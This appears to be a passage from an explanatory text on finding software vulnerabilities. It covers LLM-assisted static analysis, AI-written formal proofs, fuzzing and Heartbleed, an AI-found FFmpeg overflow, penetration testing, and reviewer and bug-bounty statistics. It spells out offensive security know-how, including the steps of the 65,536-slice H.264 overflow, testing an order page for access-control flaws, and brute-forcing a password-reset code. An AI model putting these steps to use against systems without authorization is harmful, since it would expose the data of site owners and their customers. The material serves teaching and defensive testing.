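Language models can now do some of this checking. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examines 433 alerts from an analyzer at the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 of them false. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each alert. Methods that combined a language model with further static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alerts while keeping most of the real ones. The study covered only three common types of bug at one company, but removing that many false alerts would make many otherwise unusable alert lists worth reading.

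Filtering cannot improve recall, because a filter only removes alerts. Li, Dutta and Naik (2025) therefore also use the language model before the analysis. Their system, *IRIS*, uses the model to identify which functions in a program's libraries are sources and sinks, passes these to CodeQL for taint tracking, and then uses the model to review the alerts. CodeQL alone found 27 of 120 known flaws in Java projects, and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. The improvement suggests that incomplete lists of sources and sinks caused many of the misses. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer AI agents can read code without an analyzer's alerts.

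### Replacing the search with a proof

Turing's result rules out an analyzer that is right about every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. This is called formal verification. Someone writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the machine it runs on. The proof shows that the program meets the specification for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody would have thought to try.

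Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do), took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Moving the proofs to another type of processor takes further work. Proofcraft, the company that maintains the proofs, finished proving seL4's basic correctness on AArch64 processors in 2024, and in August 2026 proved that the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorization (Proofcraft, 2026).

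Language models have greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the models suit this task unusually well because their mistakes do little harm. A small program called a proof checker reliably rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

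EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantees. An entry point is a small test program, originally written for fuzzing, that passes input to part of a library. The proofs cover 239 of these, about two per library, and show that each exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

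If the shop's image parser had such a proof, no picture under 64 megabytes could make the tested code overrun its memory on the modelled machine. That is a far stronger guarantee than any number of failed attacks could give. But the proof doesn't cover parts of the parser that the entry point never reaches, and it models a RISC-V processor, which most web servers don't use. It also defines failure much as a fuzzer does, so a parser that returned the wrong picture every time without crashing would pass.

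Other projects have gone beyond some of these limits. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, go beyond the absence of crashes and use AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including authentication and the secrecy of the initial key exchange. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but the checker verifies them, so people need to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

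In principle, the same approach could rule out the order page's flaw completely. The specification would say that the server sends an order only to the customer who placed it, and a proof would show that the code meets that specification. But if the specification said only that the page must return the requested order, the flawed page could be validly proved correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification, model and assumptions. They cite an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In their view, this shows that the method is very effective at finding bugs, but doesn't establish that the code is correct.

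Errors can also enter through code outside the proof. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) criticized the handling of a bug in libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. The bug was in a supporting component rather than the main library, but Symbolic Software called it technically accurate but misleading to blame only the component, because users still got corrupted results. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, had begun revising its documentation to state more clearly what its proofs cover and assume.

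## Fuzzers: running software on millions of generated inputs

Unlike a proof, a fuzzer needs no specification, and each failure it reports comes with an input that a programmer can use to reproduce it.

Fuzzing began after rain on a phone line added stray characters to what a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was typing, and the characters crashed ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) reproduced the effect deliberately in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities on seven versions of UNIX. Between 25% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had let an early internet worm break into computers.

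The original fuzz tests counted only crashes and endless loops as failures, so a utility that printed nonsense and exited normally passed. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the tests in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) and found that the systems had become noticeably more reliable but still failed often.

### How a fuzzer finds its way into a program

Purely random input rarely gets past a program's first checks. Suppose the shop's image parser accepts only files that begin with the characters "GIF8". Four random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and the parser rejects everything else before reaching the code that processes the image.

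Most modern fuzzers therefore use feedback from the program. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, describe a loop that most of them follow. For the image parser, it would go like this:

1. Someone supplies a few starting files, called seeds, such as small valid pictures.
2. The fuzzer picks a file from its collection and mutates it, perhaps by flipping a bit, overwriting a number or deleting a block.
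3. It runs the parser on the result and records which branches of the code the parser took.
4. If the parser crashed, the fuzzer saves the file for a programmer. If the parser reached new code, the fuzzer adds the file to its collection.
5. It returns to step 2 and continues until it reaches a goal or runs out of time.

Step 4 makes the search much faster. If the parser checks the four letters one at a time, a file with a correct "G" gets slightly further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it again. Once the fuzzer is changing the right byte, each letter takes about 256 attempts, so all four take roughly a thousand. American fuzzy lop (AFL), the fuzzer that made this approach popular, also records how often each branch runs. Wheeler (2015), in *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)*, mentions an experiment in which AFL started from a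 file containing only the word "hello" and produced valid JPEG pictures.

The feedback doesn't help if the parser compares all four letters in a single step, because an input with three correct letters then gets no further than an input with none. A valid seed solves this problem. For harder conditions, some research fuzzers analyse the code to calculate an input that satisfies them, and at least one removes the check from the program.

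Even with feedback, a fuzzer cannot try every possible input. Wheeler (2014) calculates in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that one ordinary processor would need about 13.5 sextillion years to test every input to a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers.

### Turning silent errors into crashes

A program that reads or writes outside its reserved memory often keeps running, so the fuzzer records a normal run. Sanitizers add checks to the program during compilation to catch these errors. AddressSanitizer, the best known, puts a forbidden zone around each block of reserved memory and checks reads and writes as the program runs. If the image parser copies even one pixel too many, the program stops and prints a report showing where the error happened.

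The checks are fast enough to use on a program that has to run millions of times. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) reports that AddressSanitizer slows a program by a factor of about 1.8, compared with about 20 for Valgrind, an older tool. AddressSanitizer catches nearly all accesses outside a block, but it can miss one that jumps over the forbidden zone into another block.

AddressSanitizer, a tool that fuzzers use to detect memory errors, produces far fewer false positives than static analyzers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) calls it a "perfect crash oracle" and reports no false positives so far from using it to confirm bugs in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A fuzzer's reports still need triage because an attacker may not be able to exploit a confirmed memory error.

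The oracle is also near-perfect only for errors of this kind. Some fuzzers treat an unusually long run as a failure, or run two programs that should agree and look for differences. None of these checks would catch the flaw in the shop's order page.

### Somebody has to connect the fuzzer to the code

A fuzzer produces bytes, and the code under test may expect an open network connection or a half-finished purchase. A harness is the small program that connects the two, and usually a person writes it. For libFuzzer, a fuzzer that tests code libraries from within a single process, LLVM (2015), the compiler project that develops it, says that one simple function is enough. A harness for the shop's image parser might look like this:

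```
function TestOneInput(data, size):
    picture = parse_image(data, size)
    discard(picture)
```

A fuzzing harness that calls only the image parser can't find bugs in the code that shrinks the picture for a review page, no matter how many inputs it runs. The form of the input matters too. LLVM's developers found over 20 bugs in a code-formatting tool by feeding it random bytes. But random bytes barely tested LLVM's Clang compiler, which rejects most of them early, so its developers also built inputs from whole words and symbols of the programming language.

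In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Five months later, Google reported that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (*OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025, the date of the latest official totals, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects (*OSS-Fuzz* project page).

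Even there, inadequate harnesses can leave old bugs undetected. In 2024 Google used language models to write new harnesses, which found 26 vulnerabilities. One was a memory error in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, and it had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it (The Hacker News, 2024). FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a similar case, in which repairing broken harnesses exposed a low-severity OpenSSL bug that was 25 years old.

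### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the most famous OpenSSL bug, became public on April 7, 2014. OpenSSL's "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and asking for it back. The sender also states how long the message is. OpenSSL did not check this number, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. This could include passwords and encryption keys. Wheeler cites a breach at a US hospital company that began through Heartbleed and exposed the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients.

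The bug had been in released versions for two years. Neel Mehta of Google's security team found it around March 21, 2014, while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently in early April, with a fuzzer. Their research chief told eWEEK that they had been improving a feature of Defensics, the company's testing tool. Their fuzzer was specific to the protocol, so it started with the message format, which a general fuzzer would have had to work out.

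Other methods had missed the bug for several reasons:

- **Static analyzers.** Wheeler reports that Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar would not have found it as normally configured, because OpenSSL's code passed data through too many layers for them to follow. CodeSonar could have tracked data from the network, but its makers had left this off because it was too slow. One free research tool, CQual++, reportedly did find the bug when someone tried it in April 2014.
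- **Ordinary tests.** Developers mostly tested that correct messages got correct replies, and the attack needs an incorrect message.
- **Code coverage.** Checking that tests ran every line would not have helped, since the fault was a missing check and there was no line for the tests to leave out.
- **General fuzzers.** The extra bytes came from memory that the program was allowed to read, so it usually didn't crash. AFL could also only supply files, while the heartbeat arrives over a network.

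A year after Heartbleed was disclosed, the German journalist Hanno Böck tested whether a general fuzzer could have found it. He wrote a harness in which two copies of OpenSSL talked to each other inside one program, saved their opening messages as files and had AFL alter the first one. He compiled the last vulnerable version with AddressSanitizer. After about six hours, AFL produced a message that made OpenSSL read 32,768 bytes from a 17,736-byte block, and the sanitizer stopped the program in the heartbeat function. LLVM's developers then ran libFuzzer on OpenSSL and found the bug in less than a minute.

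Böck acknowledged that a known bug is easier to find than an unknown one. He tried not to use specific knowledge of Heartbleed, but he knew which library and version to test, and that the bug was in how OpenSSL handled network messages. Arnold (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, objected that storing network messages as files would not work far beyond the opening exchanges of a few protocols. AFL's author, Zalewski (2015), asked why nobody had used AFL to find Heartbleed beforehand, and whether setting it up had been too counterintuitive. Böck answered partly that AFL had been little known in early 2014 and hard to combine with AddressSanitizer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the tools could do in 2015 than of what testers could reasonably have done in 2012. It does suggest that supplying the harness and the sanitizer was harder than the search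 that followed.

### One frame with 65,536 slices

FFmpeg already had good harnesses and sanitizers. OSS-Fuzz had found 17 vulnerabilities in it by May 2017, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz libraries like it. Even so, in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. An AI model had found the flaw by reading and running the code.

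H.264 divides each frame of video into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. While smoothing the edges of a block, the decoder sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice owns each block. Carlini and colleagues explain how the table goes wrong:

1. Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices is a 32-bit number and can go far higher.
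2. The decoder first fills the table with 65,535, meaning that no slice owns the position yet.
3. An attacker builds one frame with 65,536 slices. Counting from zero, the last is number 65,535.
4. A block in that slice, at the edge of the picture, checks for a neighbour. The table says 65,535, which matches the block's own slice number, so the decoder treats a position outside the picture as a real neighbour.
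5. The decoder writes outside its reserved memory and crashes.

The mistaken use of 65,535 dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the vulnerability critical because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit further.

Anthropic said automated tests had run the faulty line five million times (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The line does no harm unless the slice number is 65,535, and real video has only a handful of slices per frame. A fuzzer starting from real video would have to duplicate slices tens of thousands of times while keeping the file valid enough for the decoder to continue.

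Coverage feedback gives a fuzzer little help in reaching 65,536 slices. A frame with 40,000 slices runs the same code as one with 20,000, only more often. AFL does count repetitions, but it puts every count of 128 or more in the same group, so the extra slices don't cause it to keep the larger file. Fuzzers also tend to favour small files because they are faster to process. A person who noticed the mismatch between the two number sizes could write a short program to repeat a slice 65,536 times.

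### Why comparisons of fuzzers are unreliable

It might seem that a better fuzzer would solve such problems, but researchers have had trouble establishing which fuzzers are better. Klees and colleagues examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. They then spent over 50,000 hours of processor time comparing AFL with AFLFast, a modified version meant to improve on it. The apparent winner depended heavily on how they ran the test:

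| Test | Crashing inputs from AFL | Crashing inputs from AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| `nm`, one run of each | Just over 1,200 | About 800 |
| `nm`, median of 30 runs | 400 | About 1,250 |
| `nm`, with a small non-empty seed | 23 | 24 |
| `gif2png`, empty seed, after 13 hours | 0 | Nearly 40 |
| `gif2png`, empty seed, after 24 hours | 39 | 52 |

Nearly three fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs, and in 11 of them the fuzzers ran for less than five or six hours. AFLFast generally did better on the three programs that handle compiled code, such as `nm`, which lists the contents of compiled programs. It had no statistically significant advantage on the two that process images, such as `gif2png`, which converts pictures.

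Counting crashing inputs is also a poor way to count bugs, because one bug can produce thousands of them. Fuzzers try to remove duplicates, and AFL does so by comparing the code that each input reached. Klees and colleagues tested AFL's method on a program called `cxxfilt` by applying its developers' later fixes one at a time and seeing which inputs stopped crashing it. AFL had counted 57,142 "unique" crashes, and nine fixes stopped them all. Another common method, which groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, overcounted less but sometimes merged different bugs, so a programmer relying on it could discard the only evidence of a bug.

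Practice has not improved much since. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023, found that researchers often disregarded the guidelines on statistical tests. Measuring fuzzers against known bugs avoids counting the same bug more than once, but *In the Magma chamber* (2025) cites a warning from the makers of a rival benchmark that real bugs are so sparse that these scores can be misleading.

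### Each new bug costs more than the last

A fuzzer can find more bugs if it runs for longer or on more machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much this helps, using over four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that doubling the machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. But finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines. In their data, 512 machines could find in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine found in nearly six hours. Using 32 machines instead of one for eight minutes, however, added only a handful of vulnerabilities across 25 programs.

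A simple model explains both results. Suppose a random input triggers one bug in a program once in a thousand attempts, another once in two thousand, another once in four thousand, and so on. A fuzzer that has run a million inputs has probably found the first ten or so. Doubling to two million adds about one more, as does doubling again to four million. Twice as many machines would find the bugs already found twice as fast, because each input is still just as likely to trigger them.

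Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs on 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. After Google fixes these, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month should find at most about five more. They put the chance of finding one with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, at about 15% or less. This looks too low. Five bugs over a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 per doubling, so their law allows a chance of roughly one half. The 15% seems to be the share of the five bugs that one doubling would find. Even so, an attacker whose only advantage over Google is more machines running the same fuzzer is in a poor position.

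The researchers recorded ordinary runs and divided the times instead of running hundreds of machines. This assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly, which makes the cost estimates optimistic. The law is also only approximate. On the network program Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library Libxml2, coverage rose suddenly after a long slow period, probably because the fuzzer had got past an obstacle and reached a new part of the program.

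### Estimating what the fuzzer has not yet seen

Testers can use a fuzzer's records to estimate how much it has left to discover. The method, called the Good–Turing estimate after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, counts the program behaviours that the fuzzer has triggered exactly once. If there are many, there are probably many similarly rare behaviours that it has not yet triggered.

Suppose each input shows one behaviour, such as a particular path through the code, and the fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed random process. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that an input shows behaviour *i*. The next input will show something new if it shows behaviour *i* and none of the previous *n* inputs did. Adding this up over all behaviours gives

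chance of something new = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

Nobody knows the *p*ᵢ, so this is no use by itself. But let *f*₁ be the number of behaviours seen exactly once. For behaviour *i*, the one appearance could have come at any of *n* places, with the other *n* − 1 inputs showing something else, so

expected *f*₁ = Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by *n* gives the same sum as before, except that each term has one fewer factor of (1 − *p*ᵢ). That factor is nearly 1 for rare behaviours, and common behaviours contribute almost nothing to either sum after many inputs. The chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is therefore about *f*₁/*n*.

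If the fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and seen 50 behaviours exactly once, the chance is about 50 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. At a thousand inputs a second, it would see something new about every three minutes at first. Over the next 10 million inputs it should find about 50 new behaviours at most, since the rate falls as it finds them. Most would probably be harmless, so the chance of a new bug is lower still. (Capture–recapture estimates apply a similar idea to the overlap between different testers.)

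If no input has crashed the program, *f*₁ for crashes is zero, but the chance of a crash may still be above zero. If that chance were 3 in 10 million per input, 10 million inputs would produce no crash about 5% of the time. After 10 million inputs without a crash, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the chance is below 3 in 10 million per input.

These figures are less reliable for a coverage-guided fuzzer, which changes what it generates based on earlier results, so Böhme and Falk limit their probability model to fuzzers without feedback. If a coverage-guided fuzzer reaches a new part of the program, as seems to have happened in Libxml2, the rate of discovery can rise again. The estimate also holds only if the harness and seeds stay the same, since changing either changes the *p*ᵢ.

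The estimate doesn't cover an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose only one in 10¹⁵ of a fuzzer's inputs contains a frame with 65,536 slices. That flaw adds 10⁻¹⁵ to the chance of seeing something new, too little to noticeably change an estimate of 1 in 200,000. At a thousand inputs a second, the fuzzer would need about 32,000 years on average to produce such a frame. An attacker who has read the decoder's code and understood the table can build one in a single file.

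## How human testers look for flaws, and how much they differ

An attacker who builds that video file starts by guessing what the programmers assumed, in this case that no frame would ever have 65,536 slices. Penetration testers also work from such guesses, and they spend most of a test gathering enough information to make good ones.

### A penetration test of the shop

Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, though testers go back to discovery whenever an attack gives them access to something new. Suppose the online shop hires a tester for two weeks.

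The tester and the shop's owner first agree on the scope. The shop rents its server from a hosting company and sends card payments to another firm, and the owner can't authorize an attack on either. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a guide by experienced penetration testers, warns that the tester needs these companies' permission or risks breaking the law. The tester and owner also write rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. These might give the tester two customer accounts and forbid anything that could take the site offline.

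The price affects how thorough the test will be. In an example from PTES, a client pays $100,000 for a test of a hundred network addresses, or $1,000 each. A business-critical application takes far more work to test than one of these addresses, but a client might expect to pay the same $1,000 because the application has only one address. A firm paid that little has a reason to leave some of the work undone.

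The tester then spends a day or two using the shop as a customer. She buys shoes, cancels an order and returns another. Her browser's requests go through a proxy, a program that records each one and lets her change it before it reaches the shop. Her two latest orders are numbered 1041 and 1043, so somebody else presumably placed 1042. She may also run a web scanner in the background to check for routine flaws.

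She uses all this to guess what the shop's developers intended and where they might have made mistakes. The order number in the URL is an obvious place to start.

A tester can check whether an online shop lets one customer see another's orders by using two accounts of her own, so she doesn't read a stranger's data. She places an order from one account, logs in to the other and requests that order. If it appears, she knows the shop has the flaw, because the order belongs to the first account. A programmer who forgot to check who owns an order may well have forgotten other checks, so she also tries the invoice download, the cancel button and the form for changing a delivery address.

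Next she finds out how far an attacker could get. Suppose order number 1 is a test order that the owner placed before the shop opened, and it shows the email address he uses to log in as administrator. The password reset page sends him a six-digit code and allows unlimited attempts. At 50 attempts a second, she could try all one million codes in under six hours, if the code stays valid that long. As administrator, she could download the customer list. Before each step, she has to check that the rules allow it, and a screenshot of the administrator's page may be enough proof.

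Her report gives the exact requests that reproduce each flaw, what an attacker could gain from it and how to fix it. It should also list what she didn't test, or the owner may assume that the gift card page passed when she never opened it.

### Knowing what should not happen

A scanner could have sent every request in this test, but someone would have had to specify that orders are private. The tester already knew that from shopping online herself.

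Real sites have had many flaws like the one in the order page. A portal for workplace drug tests let users reach other people's results by changing the name. A site selling search advertising gave customers $50 of credit for a $30 deposit, and they kept the credit even if the deposit failed. A local television station vetted announcements before running them across the screen, but not changes people made after approval. Almost anyone who noticed what was happening in each case would see the problem.

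Testers can also be wrong about what a business intends. They might report that one customer can see another's orders when an online shop deliberately allows this within a household. But a tester who isn't sure can ask the owner, and someone can then write the answer down as a rule for a tool to check.

### Checklists and improvisation

Systematic testing from a written list can take a long time. A site with 50 pages and 50 test cases per page needs 2,500 tests. At five minutes each, they would take about 208 hours, or more than five working weeks, and the shop's tester has two weeks. If she does finish, the owner knows which tests she ran on which pages, and someone else can repeat them after the next update.

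An exploratory tester skips most of the 2,500 and follows up whatever looks odd, such as the gap between two order numbers. She can find flaws that nobody had written a test case for, but it is hard to say afterwards exactly what she covered. Each approach helps the other. Once someone has found the order page's flaw by improvising, it is easy to add "request one customer's order from another customer's account" to the list of test cases.

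A checklist may add little for someone who already knows to look for security flaws. In an experiment reported in *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed a code change with two vulnerabilities, one involving sensitive information and the other cryptography. Among reviewers who received no security instructions, 3% found the first and 21% found the second. Among those told to focus on security, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second. Some of this second group also had a checklist, but it did not significantly improve their results further.

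The uninstructed reviewers' explanations suggest that they often missed flaws because they were not looking for them. One concentrated on the code's structure and readability. Another assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

### What hackers have seen that software testers haven't

Software testers, usually employees, examine a product before release, while hackers such as bounty hunters examine it afterwards. Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten testers and fifteen hackers and found that both groups follow much the same process. They gather information about the program, learn how it works, identify where an outsider's input can enter, explore those places, recognize a flaw and report it. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* later adapted this process for teams that use automated tools.

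The groups get different results largely because their experience differs. The hackers had met many kinds of flaw through bounty programs, hacking competitions and other people's published reports. Testers had mostly learned on the job, from their employer's own products, so they knew fewer kinds. But they knew the product well and could ask its developers questions. At the shop, an employee might know exactly how the order page looks up an order and see nothing wrong with it. A hacker who has found the same flaw at five other shops would probably try changing the number within minutes.

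This explanation is plausible, but interviews can't show how many more flaws people find because of broader experience, since the 25 people weren't all given the same software to test. Length of experience seems to be a poor guide to how well someone finds flaws. Another group of researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known XSS, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective, which may be because developers can spend years building websites without ever attacking one.

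### How many reviewers are enough

If one reviewer misses a flaw, another may catch it. Suppose each reviewer finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Applying this to the detection rates from *Less is More* shows how much the number of reviewers needed depends on the flaw and on what the reviewers are looking for:

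| Flaw and instructions | One reviewer | Five reviewers | Reviewers needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information, no security instructions | 3% | 14% | 76 |
| Cryptography, no security instructions | 21% | 69% | 10 |
| Sensitive information, told to focus on security | 46% | 95% | 4 |
| Cryptography, told to focus on security | 62% | 99% | 3 |

The figure of 76 is very rough, because only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found that flaw. Still, adding a sentence of instruction would probably help more than adding several reviewers.

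Real groups usually do worse than the formula predicts, partly because people tend to plug in an average *p* for all flaws. The uninstructed reviewers found the two flaws 12% of the time on average. Using that average, the formula gives ten reviewers a 72% chance of finding any given flaw. But ten reviewers would find the cryptography flaw 91% of the time and the other only 26% of the time. The average is about 58% because the extra reviewers mostly find the easier cryptography flaw again.

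Reviewers also share blind spots. If half of all security firms train their staff to spot a certain flaw, those staff find it 80% of the time, and nobody at the other firms ever finds it, then a reviewer picked at random has a 40% chance of finding it. With five reviewers from five randomly chosen firms, the chance that at least one finds it is 92%, as the formula predicts. With five from the same randomly chosen firm, the chance is only 50%, because at least one will almost certainly find the flaw if the firm teaches it, and none will if it doesn't.

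Some evidence suggests that reviewers share blind spots in practice. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that reviewers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, tended to miss the same kinds of flaw. In an experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, many could not spot a failure to check input unless the code suggested a familiar attack, even after the researchers prompted them to look. Adding reviewers may also lower *p*, if each assumes that someone else is handling security.

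A well-chosen group can find more flaws than the formula predicts. If one reviewer always finds access-control flaws and never memory flaws, and another does the reverse, each finds half of the flaws on average. The formula predicts that the pair will find 75%, but together they find all of them. This is one argument for assigning different tasks to different people and tools.

Among the 30 developers, those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a buyer who hires more reviewers and pools their findings should expect more triage.

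### Diminishing returns in bug bounties

A bug bounty attracts people with many different backgrounds, and the company doesn't have to guess in advance whose will be useful. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed the rewards from 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. By their fitted curves, about one in 70 hunters who found a first rewarded flaw in a program went on to find a tenth in the same program. Counting each hunter's finds across all 35 programs, about one in 11 reached a tenth. Hunters who keep finding flaws therefore mostly move to new targets to find them.

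Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory that each hunter brings a unique combination of skills and mindset, which uncovers a limited number of flaws in any one piece of software. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new hunters rather than retaining those who have already done well. But a hunter may also leave because a newer program offers easier money. In the same data, each additional program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Without knowing how many hours hunters spent searching, the researchers couldn't tell whether hunters had run out of ideas or lost interest, but the advice to recruit new ones makes sense in either case.

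They also found that programs with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. This is probably because large, popular websites attract more hunters and also have more flaws to find, not because each new hunter adds slightly more than the last. For a fixed piece of software, the pooling formula predicts that each new hunter adds less, since later hunters increasingly find flaws that others have already reported.

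Less productive hunters also find severe flaws. In *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu compared HackerOne with Wooyun, a Chinese platform where hackers could report flaws in almost any organization's website, whether or not it had invited them. On Wooyun, occasional contributors as a group found almost as many severe flaws as the top hackers. A company that invited only the top-ranked hackers would have missed many of these flaws. The rankings may also reflect more than skill. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018), which examines nearly 160,000 flaws reported through Open Bug Bounty, finds a large productivity gap between hunters and suggests that their use of automated tools partly explains it.

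A change in the number of reports doesn't reliably show whether a company's software is getting safer, because the number also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Zhao and colleagues found that reports fell over time in 32 of 49 HackerOne programs, rose in 8 and showed no trend in 9. Presenting the work at a conference of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016), Grossklags argued that the decline pointed to better security if other things stayed roughly equal. They probably didn't, because new programs were drawing hunters away. On Wooyun, reports rose for 81 of 109 organizations. The researchers attributed this to poor preparation by the organizations, but the number of hackers on the platform was also growing.

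### Why a human test is hard to repeat

Manual code review is slow and expensive. A reviewer reads between 300 and 3,000 lines of code an hour, so the medical records system with nearly four million lines would take one person roughly 1,300 to 13,000 hours. Even the faster rate means about eight months of full-time reading, and reviewers become less careful over that time. Spending more money doesn't completely solve the problem, because qualified experts are in limited supply, according to Votipka (2020) in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*.

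Most tests are therefore short. PTES requires a definite end date and recommends adding 20% to the time estimate for interruptions, such as a network failure or a discovery serious enough to trigger management meetings. An attacker has no end date and can wait for the shop to add a feature.

The result also depends on the tester. Findings varied widely even among ten professionals who tested the same university network. So if last year's tester found eight flaws in the shop and this year's finds three, the owner can't tell whether the shop has improved or the new tester is weaker. Rehiring last year's tester doesn't make the comparison fair either, since she now knows the shop and will probably start with the places that were weak before. Rerunning a fuzzer with the same settings avoids this problem, though chance still affects what it finds.

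The owner can learn more by having two people test the same version of the shop separately. Suppose one finds eight flaws and the other finds six, and four of these flaws were found by both. The second tester found half of the first one's eight, which suggests that she finds about half of all the flaws and that her six are half of a total of about twelve. The two have found ten between them, so about two remain. This is the capture–recapture method, which biologists use to count fish. Like the pooling formula, it assumes that the testers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both testers will find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Two is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess.

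## From a flaw to a working exploit, by hand and by machine

An estimate like this counts every flaw equally, although some of the shop's twelve might be useless to an attacker. On the order page, changing a digit both finds the flaw and exploits it. Lee and Brumley (2026), whose *ExploitBench* tests how well AI models write exploits, describe attacks on web applications in general as essentially a single step. Memory flaws are different, because a person or tool that finds them easily may still be unable to exploit them.

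### Why a crash is not yet an attack

When a fuzzer crashes the shop's image parser, the overrun has usually corrupted data at random. An attacker wants the program to keep running and do what she chooses, so she has to control which data the overrun changes and what it writes there.

Some overruns do no harm. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a buffer declared as 10. A static analyzer would be right to flag the line, but modern compilers would round the buffer up to 16 bytes, so the copy fits.

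Modern systems also have protections against flaws that testing misses. Address randomization puts a program in a different part of memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where anything is. A stack canary is a secret value placed beside important data. An overrun that reaches the data also changes the canary, and the program stops when it detects the change. A sandbox confines the code that handles untrusted input, so taking over that code gives an attacker little access to the rest of the computer.

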